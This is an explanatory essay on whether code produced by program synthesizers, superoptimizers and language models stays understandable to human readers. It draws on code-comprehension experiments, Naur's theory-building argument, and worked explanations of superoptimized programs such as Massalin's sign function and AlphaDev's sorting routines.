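# Whether machine-synthesized code stays legible to people at scale

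## What synthesized programs are, and what it means to understand one

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program from a specification, a statement of what the program must do. A compiler also produces code automatically, but it translates a program that a person has already written in full. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) describe a synthesizer as searching a space of possible programs for one that fits the specification.

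Specifications come in several forms. The strictest is a logical formula. To specify a program that returns the largest number m in a list ℓ, one writes that m belongs to ℓ and that m ≥ x for every x in ℓ. People also specify programs with tests, descriptions in ordinary language, pairs of inputs and outputs, or a slow program for which they want a faster equivalent. A complete formula is often as hard to write as the program itself. Examples are easy to give, but many different programs can fit the same examples. FlashFill, the synthesizer inside Microsoft Excel, may have millions of programs in its search space that turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and most of them produce results the user did not want on other names.

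When the specification leaves that much open, somebody has to judge the result by other means. Gulwani and colleagues consider the user the best judge for most purposes, as someone who can inspect the candidate program by hand. Such inspection requires a program that the user can follow.

### Four sources of machine-written code

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that computes a given function. The simplest designs try sequences in order of length and compare each with the original code. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) traces these tools from Massalin's exhaustive enumerator to STOKE, which searches by making random changes.

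Evolutionary search starts with a population of programs, alters the better ones, and keeps the offspring that a scoring function ranks highest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this cycle in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model alters the programs and the user supplies the scoring function.

A library-learning system solves a batch of small tasks, extracts the pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and stores them as reusable functions, or abstractions. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) favors solutions that work and a library that keeps the total description length small, meaning the combined size of the library and the programs written in it.

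A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of existing code and prose, and its developers often train it further with a reward for code that passes tests. The four sources overlap. *SuperCoder* (2025), for instance, used reinforcement learning to turn a language model into a superoptimizer. The model's assembly programs passed 95.0% of tests and ran on average 1.46 times as fast as code from the standard compiler gcc at a high optimization setting.

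Program synthesis can reward code for correctness, speed, a task score, total size, or likeness to existing text, but none of these rewards involves a human reader. Code from a language model tends to look like a person's code because people wrote most of what the model learned from. Rewarding the model for passing tests adds no incentive to preserve that resemblance.

Some researchers also score programs on qualities that matter to a reader. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, offer an optional score for simplicity, assigned by a separate call to a language model. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find programs that model how players choose their moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors. It scored each candidate on both its fit to the data and its Halstead effort, a number computed from the operators and operands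 in the program's text. Both papers rely on a language model or a formula to judge simplicity, and nobody checks during the search whether a person can follow the program.

### The claim that programs are interpretable

Papers on synthesis often present interpretability as an inherent property of programs. *TerpreT* (2016), on learning programs from examples, lists as the first advantage of source code over neural network weights that "source code is interpretable", meaning that a person can inspect, debug and modify it. Ellis and colleagues write that "by design, programs are richly human-interpretable". More recently, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces components of a neural network with short programs, partly on the ground that people can read programs and machines can verify them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, in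 which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, is more careful and claims only that a program tends to be easier to interpret than a raw solution, such as a long list of numbers.

The claim has real support. Programmers already know how to work with code and have debuggers for it. As Gulwani and colleagues point out, when people choose the grammar the synthesizer builds from, the resulting programs are written in terms that people selected. Anyone can also run a program one call at a time and log what happens.

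The claim also holds up well in one much-cited industrial case. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score of the machine is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and, other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The two ratios add up to the least when c equals m, so the rule favors machines that have plenty of room and on which the job would use up both resources evenly. A competent programmer can work this out in a few minutes. The function recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, lists interpretability, debuggability and predictability among its advantages. Novikov and colleagues report that these qualities,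 along with better performance, decided the choice against a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

The function is seven lines long, however, and researchers express the same confidence about programs that are much less clear. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning*, call programs "inherently interpretable" and use them to explain the moves of a neural network that steers an agent through a maze. One of their synthesized programs nests functions inside functions and uses numbered placeholders for variables. With some patience, a reader can reduce it to a single rule: compare the cell in front of the agent with another cell nearby, step forward if the two differ, and turn left if they are the same. The reader still can't tell why the program uses this rule. If the cell in front is a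 wall and the other cell is empty, the rule sends the agent into the wall. The program reproduces a short recorded stretch of the agent's moves, which is all the search required, and Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that explanations from partial imitation can be wrong.

A person can read every instruction in an explicit program and still not understand the program. The word "interpretable" can mean that a program is readable or that it is understandable. Being readable is not enough to make a program understandable, since a neural network written out as its multiplications and additions is an explicit program too.

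### Three tests of understanding

A program's legibility is how well a competent person can understand it with ordinary tools and in a reasonable amount of time. It depends on the reader and the time available as well as on the code. Someone who understands a program can explain how it works, predict what it does on new inputs, and change it correctly.

These tests resemble the tasks that experimenters already give programmers. According to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020), participants in these experiments answer questions about a piece of code, fill in missing parts, extend or modify it, or look for bugs. In many studies, participants also rate how understandable the code is. Ratings are weaker evidence, because the features that make code look clear may differ from those that help people work with it.

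Readability is narrower. It is the ease with which a person can take in the text of a program, and familiar control structures and simple variable names improve it. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) treats it as a property of the code, whereas comprehension is something a person achieves to a greater or lesser degree, and points to evidence that readability and comprehensibility do not necessarily go together. (The research literature often uses "legible" more narrowly still. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) the word has to do with how code is presented.)

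A five-line function in the Python language makes the difference plain:

```python
def steps(n, count=0):
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The function is about as easy to read as code can be. Until n reaches 1, it halves n if n is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and it counts the rounds. Starting from 5, it passes through 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1, and returns 5, the number of rounds.

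A beginner can explain every line of the program, but nobody can explain why the loop always ends, because nobody knows whether it does. The claim that it always ends is the Collatz conjecture, which was still open in late 2026, according to ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics and publish computer-checked proofs. According to the survey of the problem in *A Possible Proof of Collatz Conjecture*, computers have confirmed that every starting number up to 2.95 × 10²⁰ reaches 1. ProofAtlas also carries a September 2026 result by Lech Mazur, who proved that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps.

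Predicting the function's output is harder. It returns 10 for 26 and 18 for 28, but 111 for 27, after n has climbed as high as 9,232. Mazur's bound for 27 would be about 34 steps, so 27 is outside the fraction of numbers that the bound covers. No general shortcut is known, so a reader who wants the answer for a new number has to run the code.

Whether a reader can change the function correctly depends on the change. Anyone can make it return the highest value reached instead of the count. But a reader cannot see by looking at the third line that replacing its plus sign with a minus would make the call with 5 loop forever, through 14, 7, 20 and 10 and back to 5.

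The function is admittedly a curiosity, chosen because its difficulty lies in number theory rather than in the code, and most five-line functions are predictable. But synthesizers do produce programs whose output a reader cannot predict. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve mainly evolves search heuristics, which are programs that search for a good mathematical object. A mathematician may follow such a heuristic line by line and still have to run it to learn which object it finds.

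A program's behavior can also be easy to predict even when its code is hard to read. DreamCoder learned to sort lists of numbers, but written in the system's starting vocabulary, its solution takes 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues describe it as long and cryptic. Once someone has established that the program sorts, anyone can predict its output on a new list without reading the code, but explaining or modifying the code remains hard.

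### Three meanings of scale

Arguments about whether legibility survives "at scale" often run together three situations that make different demands on a reader.

One is the single long program. FunSearch evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve, according to Novikov and colleagues, evolves up to hundreds of lines across several functions and components. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, it made 15 successive mutations to one program, changing its optimizer, starting values, loss function and tuning parameter ranges. A reader can hold the seven-line scheduling rule in mind all at once, but in the longer program one line's effect may depend on another about a hundred lines away, and the reader has to find out which of these dependencies matter.

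Another is the deep stack of functions that call each other, each of which may be tiny. The system of Eberhardinger and colleagues extracted 114 functions for its maze task and named them by number. The function f12 fits on one line, but it calls f11, which calls f8 and f1, so a reader has to open at least three other definitions to understand it. Three further functions, f45, f49 and f113, do the same thing with different code, which a reader discovers only by working through each one. A deep stack can still be readable. With its learned library, DreamCoder's sorting program takes five calls instead of 32. It relies on a component four layers down, and Ellis and colleagues can read the whole program as "get the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3" and so on, but only because somebody worked out that the component returns the nth largest number.

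Scale can also mean more code than anyone has time to read. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little supervision, adds 2,000 lines a day to a project, and a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour. Each day's output takes ten hours to read, so the reviewer is behind after the first day, however clear the individual functions are. Evolutionary search also generates code in bulk, thousands of candidates for AlphaEvolve and millions for FunSearch, but it discards nearly all of them and people need to read only what is kept, whereas the agent's code stays in the project. Good names would make the maze library much easier to read, because its trouble is that f12 means nothing by itself. They would save this reviewer some minutes per function but still leave most of the backlog unread.

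## How people read code, and what names and size do to comprehension

Programmers usually come to understand a program by building a mental model of what it does and how, rather than by reading it from top to bottom. They check the model against the code until it is good enough for the task. They do this in two main ways, and most programmers switch between them.

A programmer who knows what kind of program they are reading can start by guessing what it contains. Someone who opens a payroll program, for example, expects tax rates and a loop over employees, and looks for them. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) quotes Brooks's influential model, which describes comprehension as a "successive top-down refinement of hypotheses" about how the program relates to its subject. Brooks used the term "beacons" for code fragments that signal a familiar structure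 or operation. A beacon may be a single line whose wording hints at what it does, or a larger piece that hints at the program's main goal. According to *Source Code Comprehension*, a beacon can confirm a guess or prompt a new one, and experts seem to rely on beacons while novices do not.

Without a guess to start from, the reader has to work up from individual statements. Working memory holds only a few items at once, so the reader keeps grouping several lines into one idea. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes this grouping, called chunking, as critical to program comprehension and used in many other tasks. The function below is a Python version of one that Avidan and Feitelson showed to professional developers, with letters in place of names, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017).

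```python
def xxx(a, b, c):
    d = max(b, 0)
    e = min(len(a), c) - 1
    while e > d:
        a[d], a[e] = a[e], a[d]
        d = d + 1
        e = e - 1
```

The fifth line swaps two entries of the list a. An experienced reader recognizes a swap at a glance and remembers it as one item. The next two lines move d up and e down, so the loop swaps an outer pair, then the pair inside it, and so on until the two positions meet, which reverses the order of the entries. The reader can now forget d and e and use a short trace to find out what b and c are for. If the list is p, q, r, s, t, with b = 1 and c = 4, then d starts at q and e at s, because Python counts positions from 0. The function swaps those two and stops, leaving p, s, r, q, t. The entry at position 4, t, has not moved, so the reversed range ends just before position c.

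A reader who has got this far may still know little about the program's purpose. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* describes Pennington's distinction between a program model, which covers the elementary operations and the order in which they run, and a situation model, which covers the program's goals and the data flow that serves them. The developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment all correctly described the function as a series of actions, but none of them said that it reversed anything. Similarly, a reader of the maze program in the previous section can state the rule but not the reason for it.

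### What names contribute

Avidan and Feitelson wanted to know how much of this work good names save. They took six Java methods (functions) of 15 to 30 lines from popular open-source libraries and asked nine developers at one Israeli company to work out what each method does. They hid the method names throughout. Developers saw the original variable names for some methods. For the others, they first saw single letters, then received the real names of the parameters (the method's inputs) and the local variables (those used inside it) in two steps, in random order. They could not run the code. The table shows how long they took to answer.

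| Method | Original names | Starting from single letters |
|---|---|---|
| reverse | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| indexOfAny | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
| substringsBetween | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
| repeat | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
| replaceChars | 4.5–10 min, two of four wrong | 8–12 min, all correct |
| abbreviateMiddle | one gave up after 21 min, one wrong | about the same time, all correct |

The difference is statistically significant for the first three methods, even though each group had only a handful of people. The times in the right-hand column probably understate how much missing names slow developers down, because those who got stuck were soon given some real names. All six who started "reverse" with letters found the answer only after they saw the parameter names. They also noticed the "− 1" that makes the range stop early only because of the name endIndexExclusive.

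In the other three methods the original names gave no clear advantage, and in two of them they seem to have done harm. The method replaceChars replaces individual characters, but its parameter names, searchChars and replaceChars, led three of the four developers who saw them to assume an ordinary search-and-replace on whole strings. Two never gave up that assumption. In abbreviateMiddle, a variable held a number although its name suggested text. Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen these methods for their bad names and had not noticed the problem when they started. A name suggests to the reader what the code does, and a wrong suggestion can be worse than none. This also applies to names that a tool has guessed for a compiled program.

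Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested whether people could predict a function's output, rather than explain what it does. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates twelve questions each, and each question asked for the exact output of a function given an input. The 20 functions, half in JavaScript and half in Python, each had fewer than 15 lines before the researchers altered them. Some students saw a function as written, apart from a neutral function name. Others saw it with meaningless variable names, with plausible but wrong names taken from unrelated code, or with its control flow (the order in which instructions run) made more indirect. A final version combined indirect control flow with meaningless names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

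| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| Meaningless names | 21.3 | 52.5 | 38.7 |
| Misleading names | 26.2 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Rerouted control flow | 25.8 | 42.6 | 34.1 |
| Rerouted, meaningless names | 15.9 | 48.2 | 31.1 |

The right-hand column is only weak evidence that bad names hurt comprehension a little and tangled control flow hurts it more. Each figure there rests on between 106 and 131 answers, and the nine-point gap between the top and the bottom is only about one and a half times the standard error, so chance could account for it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 27-point drop in JavaScript, which is more than three times its standard error. In Python, students did better with meaningless names than with the original ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names invited hasty guesses, which would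 fit the replaceChars result, but the gain is less than twice its standard error. They also used different obfuscation tools for the two languages.

The times are more consistent. Students spent an average of 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute longer on the altered versions. When the names were misleading, students who answered correctly tended to take longer than those who answered incorrectly, presumably because they had stopped trusting the names and traced the data instead.

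Predicting a function's output also takes persistence. One function computes a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, and students had to calculate a term whose value is 927. Only one of twelve answers to the original and misleadingly named versions was right. A student could understand the rule and still give up on the arithmetic.

### Why scores computed from the text predict so little

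A formula that measured how hard code is to understand would be useful in program synthesis, because the search could avoid programs that people cannot follow. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 candidate measures. Most were computed from the code, such as line length, the number of loops, and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. The 121 also included readability scores that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings, and measures of documentation and of the reader's experience.

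Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether various measures correlated with how well people understood code. Sixty-three people, most of them students, each studied up to eight Java methods from a pool of 50. They could look up other code and search the web. When they said they had understood a method, it disappeared from the screen and they answered three questions about it, such as what a particular call was for. This produced 444 evaluations. After dropping measures that nearly duplicated others, the researchers had 73 left. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, none of these correlated more strongly than about 0.16 with any indicator of understanding, and 51 did not reach 0.1 on any indicator.

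Understanding code depends on what the reader already knows. Scalabrino and colleagues describe a four-line snippet that fetches a browser cookie and attaches it to a request. It is short and well named, and would get a high score on any readability measure, but a programmer who has never used the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing. In their data, understanding varied slightly more among people reading the same method than among methods read by the same person. A score based only on the code's text can't reflect those differences between readers.

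Such scores also don't measure whether the text is accurate. Name length, for example, cannot distinguish an apt name from a misleading one of the same length. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between name length and correct answers.

Combining measures helps somewhat. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability Reanalyzed* (Trockman and colleagues, MSR 2018) applied a combined model to an earlier, smaller version of the data. Given one method that readers had understood and one that they had not, the model would rank the two correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With more data, Scalabrino and colleagues raised this to 72%, but their best model still misclassified a third of the cases. Lavazza, Abualkishik and Liu found that Cognitive Complexity, a newer measure designed to track human effort more closely, correlates with understanding only about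 as well as the traditional measures do.

Models that predict how hard code is to understand may do poorly because they don't account for what the code means. Verifiers, which try to prove that a program is free of certain errors, raise false alarms when the reasoning gets too involved. Feldman and colleagues found a small correlation, 0.23, between the number of false alarms and how hard people found the code. In *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro therefore added the number of alarms from four verifiers to models of the kind Scalabrino and colleagues had used. They trained more than two thousand models, with and without the alarm counts, and found no significant improvement. Nearly half of the models did worse than a naive baseline. In *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025), the same researchers attributed the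 poor performance of such models to noise in the human measurements they are trained on.

Readers can't reliably judge whether they understand code. De Silva and colleagues reused 440 evaluations from Scalabrino and colleagues. Readers claimed to understand the method in 304 of them, but in 89 of those (29%) they got at least two of the three questions about it wrong. Scalabrino and colleagues also interviewed five experienced developers. One was confident about a method until they asked him to describe it precisely, when he realized he didn't know why it contained a loop.

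These results weaken the case for simplicity scores like the Halstead effort used in the rock-paper-scissors search, since Halstead's measures are among those that have tracked human understanding poorly. But the methods in Scalabrino's study were all between 18 and 75 lines long, a range in which length is a poor guide to difficulty. A score could still be useful for telling a ten-line program from one of ten thousand lines.

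### The arithmetic of size

The naming experiment gives a rough idea of how fast people can understand code. Developers who saw the real variable names in indexOfAny, a 27-line method, needed 2 to 7 minutes, or 230 to 810 lines an hour. Those who started with single-letter names needed 12.5 to 22 minutes, or 74 to 130 lines an hour. These are speeds for understanding one small method, not for a professional code inspection, but they can be scaled up to a program of a million lines, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

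| | Lines an hour | Hours for a million lines | Working years for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 230–810 | 1,200–4,300 | 0.6–2.2 |
| Starting from single letters | 74–130 | 7,700–13,600 | 3.9–6.8 |

When names are missing, a job of months or a couple of years takes four to seven years. People can go faster, but their understanding is less reliable. In Scalabrino's study, readers took an average of 143 seconds to say they had understood a method of 18 to 75 lines, a rate of roughly 450 to 1,900 lines an hour. However, 29% of their claims to have understood a method were wrong.

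The estimate is probably too low for a real program. Avidan and Feitelson deliberately chose utility methods that make sense on their own, whereas most functions in a large system depend on others. A million lines split into 27-line functions gives about 37,000 functions and 686 million possible pairs. The functions in nearly all of those pairs are unrelated, but the reader has to find out which ones are related. Ten readers could divide the lines between them and finish in a tenth of the time, but each would know only a tenth of the program.

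Nobody reads a million lines of code in order. A programmer who wants to change how invoices are printed looks for the code that prints them and trusts names and boundaries enough to skip the rest. A large program can therefore be legible for a particular purpose even if nobody has read all of it. If the names were single letters, the programmer could find the invoice code only by reading through the program.

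### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that any amount of reading would be enough to understand a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which having a theory of something means being able to do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

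In one of the two cases Naur drew on, group A had written a compiler and group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Although group B had the annotated code, extensive design documents and access to group A for advice, several of its proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have ruined its design. Group A spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over the compiler without group A's help, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

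The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and they easily solved problems that other teams could not solve with full documentation. At the speeds measured for well-named methods, someone could read 200,000 lines in six weeks to five months. Naur's experts evidently knew things that the other teams would not have learned from that much reading.

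Naur argued that a programmer's theory of a program goes beyond its documentation in three ways. The programmer can explain which aspect of the world each part of the program corresponds to, say why each part is the way it is, and respond sensibly to a request for change. His argument rests mainly on the third. There are usually many correct ways to make a change, and choosing one that fits the design means seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that people can't reduce their sense of such resemblances to rules, just as they can't for faces or the taste of wine, so they can't fully document it. He concluded that recovering a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and thought a new team would usually do better to start again.

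Many programmers find Naur's claim too strong. CodeUtopia's *in defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) quotes one of them, the blogger Sean Goedecke, who objects that any effective engineer at a large company knows Naur is wrong about this. Barn and Clark insist that people must be able to state the theory of a program independently of the program itself, since otherwise they could test it only late in a project.

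The best reply to Naur uses his own evidence. He writes that the facilities group B missed were "discussed at length" in the documentation. *Holding A Theory*, a post on the blog codepoetics, infers that group B had the information but did not know which parts of it mattered. On this reading, the compiler case is a failure of teaching, and better documents or clearer examples in the code might have prevented it. If so, readers can recover part of a program's theory from the program itself, and how much they recover depends on how its programmers wrote it.

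*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of how much knowledge code can record, using a short program that calculates how much radiation from a radiotherapy machine reaches a chosen depth in water. One of its constants comes from a physics table named in a comment. Another comes from a measurement recorded in the file, and a test repeats the measurement and fails if the computed dose is off by two percent or more. A newcomer can see where the numbers came from and check whether they still hold. But the program doesn't explain why two percent is close enough, which is the kind of justification Naur had in mind.

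Naur's position was less absolute than the phrase "strictly impossible" suggests. He allowed that a new team might, with great effort, revive a dead program, though their theory of it would differ from the original and might not quite match the code. That theory may still be good enough to work with. Two cases from one man's experience show that the text can leave out something important, but not that readers can never make up for it.

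Unlike group B, people who maintain a synthesized program have no group A to ask. The people who wrote the specification can explain the goal, but many details of an evolved program may have no justification except that this version scored best. A coding agent is a poor substitute for the original team because, as Goedecke points out, today's agents cannot retain a theory of the code and have to rebuild it each time. Naur's advice to start afresh doesn't carry over easily either, because a human team learns how a program works by rewriting it, while running the synthesizer again produces another program that nobody yet understands.

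## Superoptimized code and how people came to explain it

People have nonetheless worked out how some synthesized programs operate without an original team to ask. Many of the best-documented cases come from superoptimizers, whose output can look very different from anything a person would write.

Superoptimizers share a basic loop that can produce correct code without anyone knowing why it works. The tool proposes a sequence of instructions, by enumeration or random change, runs it on a few test inputs, and discards it if an answer is wrong. A slower check, often a mathematical proof, then establishes whether a surviving sequence matches the original program on every input. The tool keeps the shortest or fastest sequence that passes.

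Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) enumerated instruction sequences for a Motorola processor, starting with the shortest. Its first version turned each candidate into a logical formula and compared that with the formula for the original program. It checked about 40 programs a second, which limited it to sequences of three instructions. Massalin then switched to running the candidates on hand-picked inputs. For a function that returns the sign of a number, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input. At 50,000 programs a second, the search reached 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin dropped the formal check and read the surviving programs to confirm they were correct, which was not difficult because they had only about 4 to 13 instructions.

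### Three instructions for the sign of a number

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. Most programmers would write it with comparisons and jumps. On the Motorola processor this typically took eight instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four. On Intel's 8086 processor, three are enough:

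```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

Massalin printed this version in an appendix and explained only the first line. In it, ax and dx are 16-bit registers, small storage slots inside the processor. Cox (2008) points out in *Superoptimizer* that the number starts in ax and its sign ends up in dx.

The program relies on the carry flag, a bit that the processor sets when an addition carries past the top digit or a subtraction borrows from beyond it. First, cwd fills dx with copies of the sign bit of ax, so dx becomes 0 if ax is positive or zero, and sixteen ones, which the processor treats as −1, if ax is negative. Next, neg ax subtracts ax from zero, which requires a borrow and sets the carry flag to 1 unless ax was 0. Finally, adc dx, dx adds dx to itself and then adds the carry flag.

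| After | Input 5 | Input 0 | Input −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cwd | dx = 0, carry unchanged | dx = 0, carry unchanged | dx = −1, carry unchanged |
| neg ax | ax = −5, carry = 1 | ax = 0, carry = 0 | ax = 5, carry = 1 |
| adc dx, dx | dx = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | dx = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | dx = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |

These three cases cover all 65,536 possible inputs, because the program treats all positive numbers alike and all negative numbers alike. It even works for −32,768, whose negation doesn't fit in 16 bits, because the program uses only the carry flag from the negation and ignores the new value of ax.

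A reader who has seen this table can explain the program and predict its output, but would find it harder to change than an ordinary version. To make the ordinary version return 2 for positive numbers, a programmer would find the line that returns 1 and edit it. The superoptimized version has no such line, because the 1 comes from adding the carry flag to twice zero. The programmer would have to add instructions or run the search again.

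Massalin found that some tricks recur. The pair of instructions that extracts the sign in the Motorola version also appears in the program for absolute values, and another short sequence selects one of two values in both the minimum and maximum functions. Readers who have learned such a trick can recognize it the next time, much as they recognize a swap.

Algebra can also explain a program. One of Massalin's examples converts a two-digit decimal number, stored with four bits for each digit, into ordinary binary. If the digits are H and L, the stored bits have the value 16H + L. The program isolates 16H, divides it by 8 to get 2H, and subtracts that from the original value three times, leaving 10H + L. An 18-instruction program for eight digits starts with the same six operations, which convert four pairs of digits at once.

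### A different way to multiply

Exhaustive search soon becomes too slow. Massalin's searches chose from only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, but a modern Intel-type processor has nearly 400 for 64-bit work alone. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee of finding the best program to search this much larger space. Their tool, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and scores each result, with lower scores being better. The score is the number of output bits that differ from the original program's on the test inputs, plus an estimate of the running time. STOKE accepts any change that lowers the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. A verifier then checks the most promising programs.

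The main example is a piece of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The code, part of a method called Montgomery multiplication, multiplies a 64-bit number by another that arrives in two 32-bit halves, adds two more 64-bit numbers, and returns a 128-bit result. With full optimization, the compiler gcc produced code that does four smaller multiplications and combines the results, as in long multiplication. STOKE's version has 11 instructions and multiplies only once. It is 16 lines shorter than gcc's, runs 1.6 times as fast, and is slightly faster than the assembly code that OpenSSL's experts wrote by hand.

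The instructions fall into four groups. In this notation, the register that receives the result comes last.

| Instructions | What they do together |
|---|---|
| shlq 32, rcx; mov edx, edx; xorq rdx, rcx | Join the two 32-bit halves into one number |
| movq rcx, rax; mulq rsi | Multiply, leaving the upper half of the product in rdx and the lower half in rax |
| addq r8, rdi; adcq 0, rdx; addq rdi, rax; adcq 0, rdx | Add the other two numbers, passing any carry to the upper half |
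| movq rdx, r8; movq rax, rdi | Put the two halves of the result where the caller expects them |

Only mov edx, edx is really puzzling, because it seems to copy a register to itself. But edx is the lower half of the 64-bit register rdx, and on this processor, writing to the lower half sets the upper half to zero. Without it, any leftover bits in the upper half would corrupt the joined number. A maintainer who deleted the instruction as useless would introduce a bug that appears only when the upper half isn't already zero.

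Schkufza and colleagues note that no series of short optimizations would turn gcc's code into STOKE's. Someone who knows gcc's version therefore has to understand STOKE's from scratch. That is easy in this case because the processor's manual explains the multiplication instruction.

### Optimizations that compiler developers could adopt

*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) presents Souper, a tool for finding improvements to compilers. Souper works on the intermediate code of LLVM, a set of compiler tools that many programming languages rely on. For each small calculation in a program, it uses an automatic solver to look for a way to get the same result with less computation and to prove that the two calculations are equivalent.

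One example is a function that takes a number z and a condition. If the condition holds, the function sets x to 3z and y to z. Otherwise it sets both to 2z. It then returns x + y. Since the sum is 4z either way, Souper replaces the calculation with a single instruction that shifts z two binary places to the left.

A developer can check a replacement like this at a glance, and developers of LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler implemented some of Souper's suggestions by hand. But Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations while compiling LLVM. If a developer spent five minutes on each, reading them all would take around 660 hours, or four months of full-time work.

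### AlphaDev's missing instruction

DeepMind's AlphaDev brought superoptimization to wide public attention. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. It treats programming as a game in which each move adds one instruction. They trained a neural network to choose moves leading to correct programs that are short or fast. AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version they compared it with.

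The human version sorts the numbers A, B and C in three steps, ordering B and C, then A and C, then A and B. Each step takes four instructions. One copies a value to a spare register, one compares two values, and two move values depending on the result. Without the copy, a move could overwrite a value the program still needs. Three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them bring the total to 18.

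AlphaDev leaves out the copy in the last step. After the first step, B is at most C, so the remaining steps can put the smallest of the three numbers in first place by computing min(A, B) instead of the usual min(A, B, C).

The human version uses the extra instruction to copy the smaller of A and C into the register that will hold the smallest number, but that register already contains A. If B is no larger than the smaller of A and C, B replaces whatever is in the register, so the copy makes no difference. Otherwise A must be the smallest number, because B is at most C, and A is already in the right register. Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the swap move.

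AlphaDev also sped up the decoding of numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. One bit in each byte indicates whether another byte follows. Programs usually need one instruction to test this bit and another to clear it. Mankowitz and colleagues explain that AlphaDev found a single addition that clears the bit and sets a flag if the bit was 1. The sign function uses its neg instruction similarly, for the flag it sets.

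### Back into C++, and into other people's hands

DeepMind's researchers translated the sorting programs from assembly into C++ to make them "more usable for people" (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*). Gelmi submitted the C++ code to LLVM's C++ library in January 2022 (*Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*), and Klauser committed it in April. For sorting five numbers, the researchers chose a 43-instruction program over their shortest, which had 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++. In their tests, the new code was up to 70% faster at sorting five elements and about 1.7% faster at sorting more than 250,000.

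The translation also recorded why the swap move works. In LLVM's source code, a comment on the helper function `__partially_sorted_swap` states the assumption that the second and third values are already in order. The assembly program depends on the same assumption but doesn't state it. Calling the helper with 3, 2, 1 violates the assumption, so it returns 3, 2, 3 and the 1 is lost.

Within days of DeepMind publishing its assembly listing for sorting three items, an outside programmer ran it and found that it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3 (Justine, 2023, *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*). The listing left out the first step, so it worked only if two of the numbers were already in order. Justine learned this from the comment in the C++ library, then supplied the missing step, identified the instruction AlphaDev had removed, and translated the whole set of routines into plain C.

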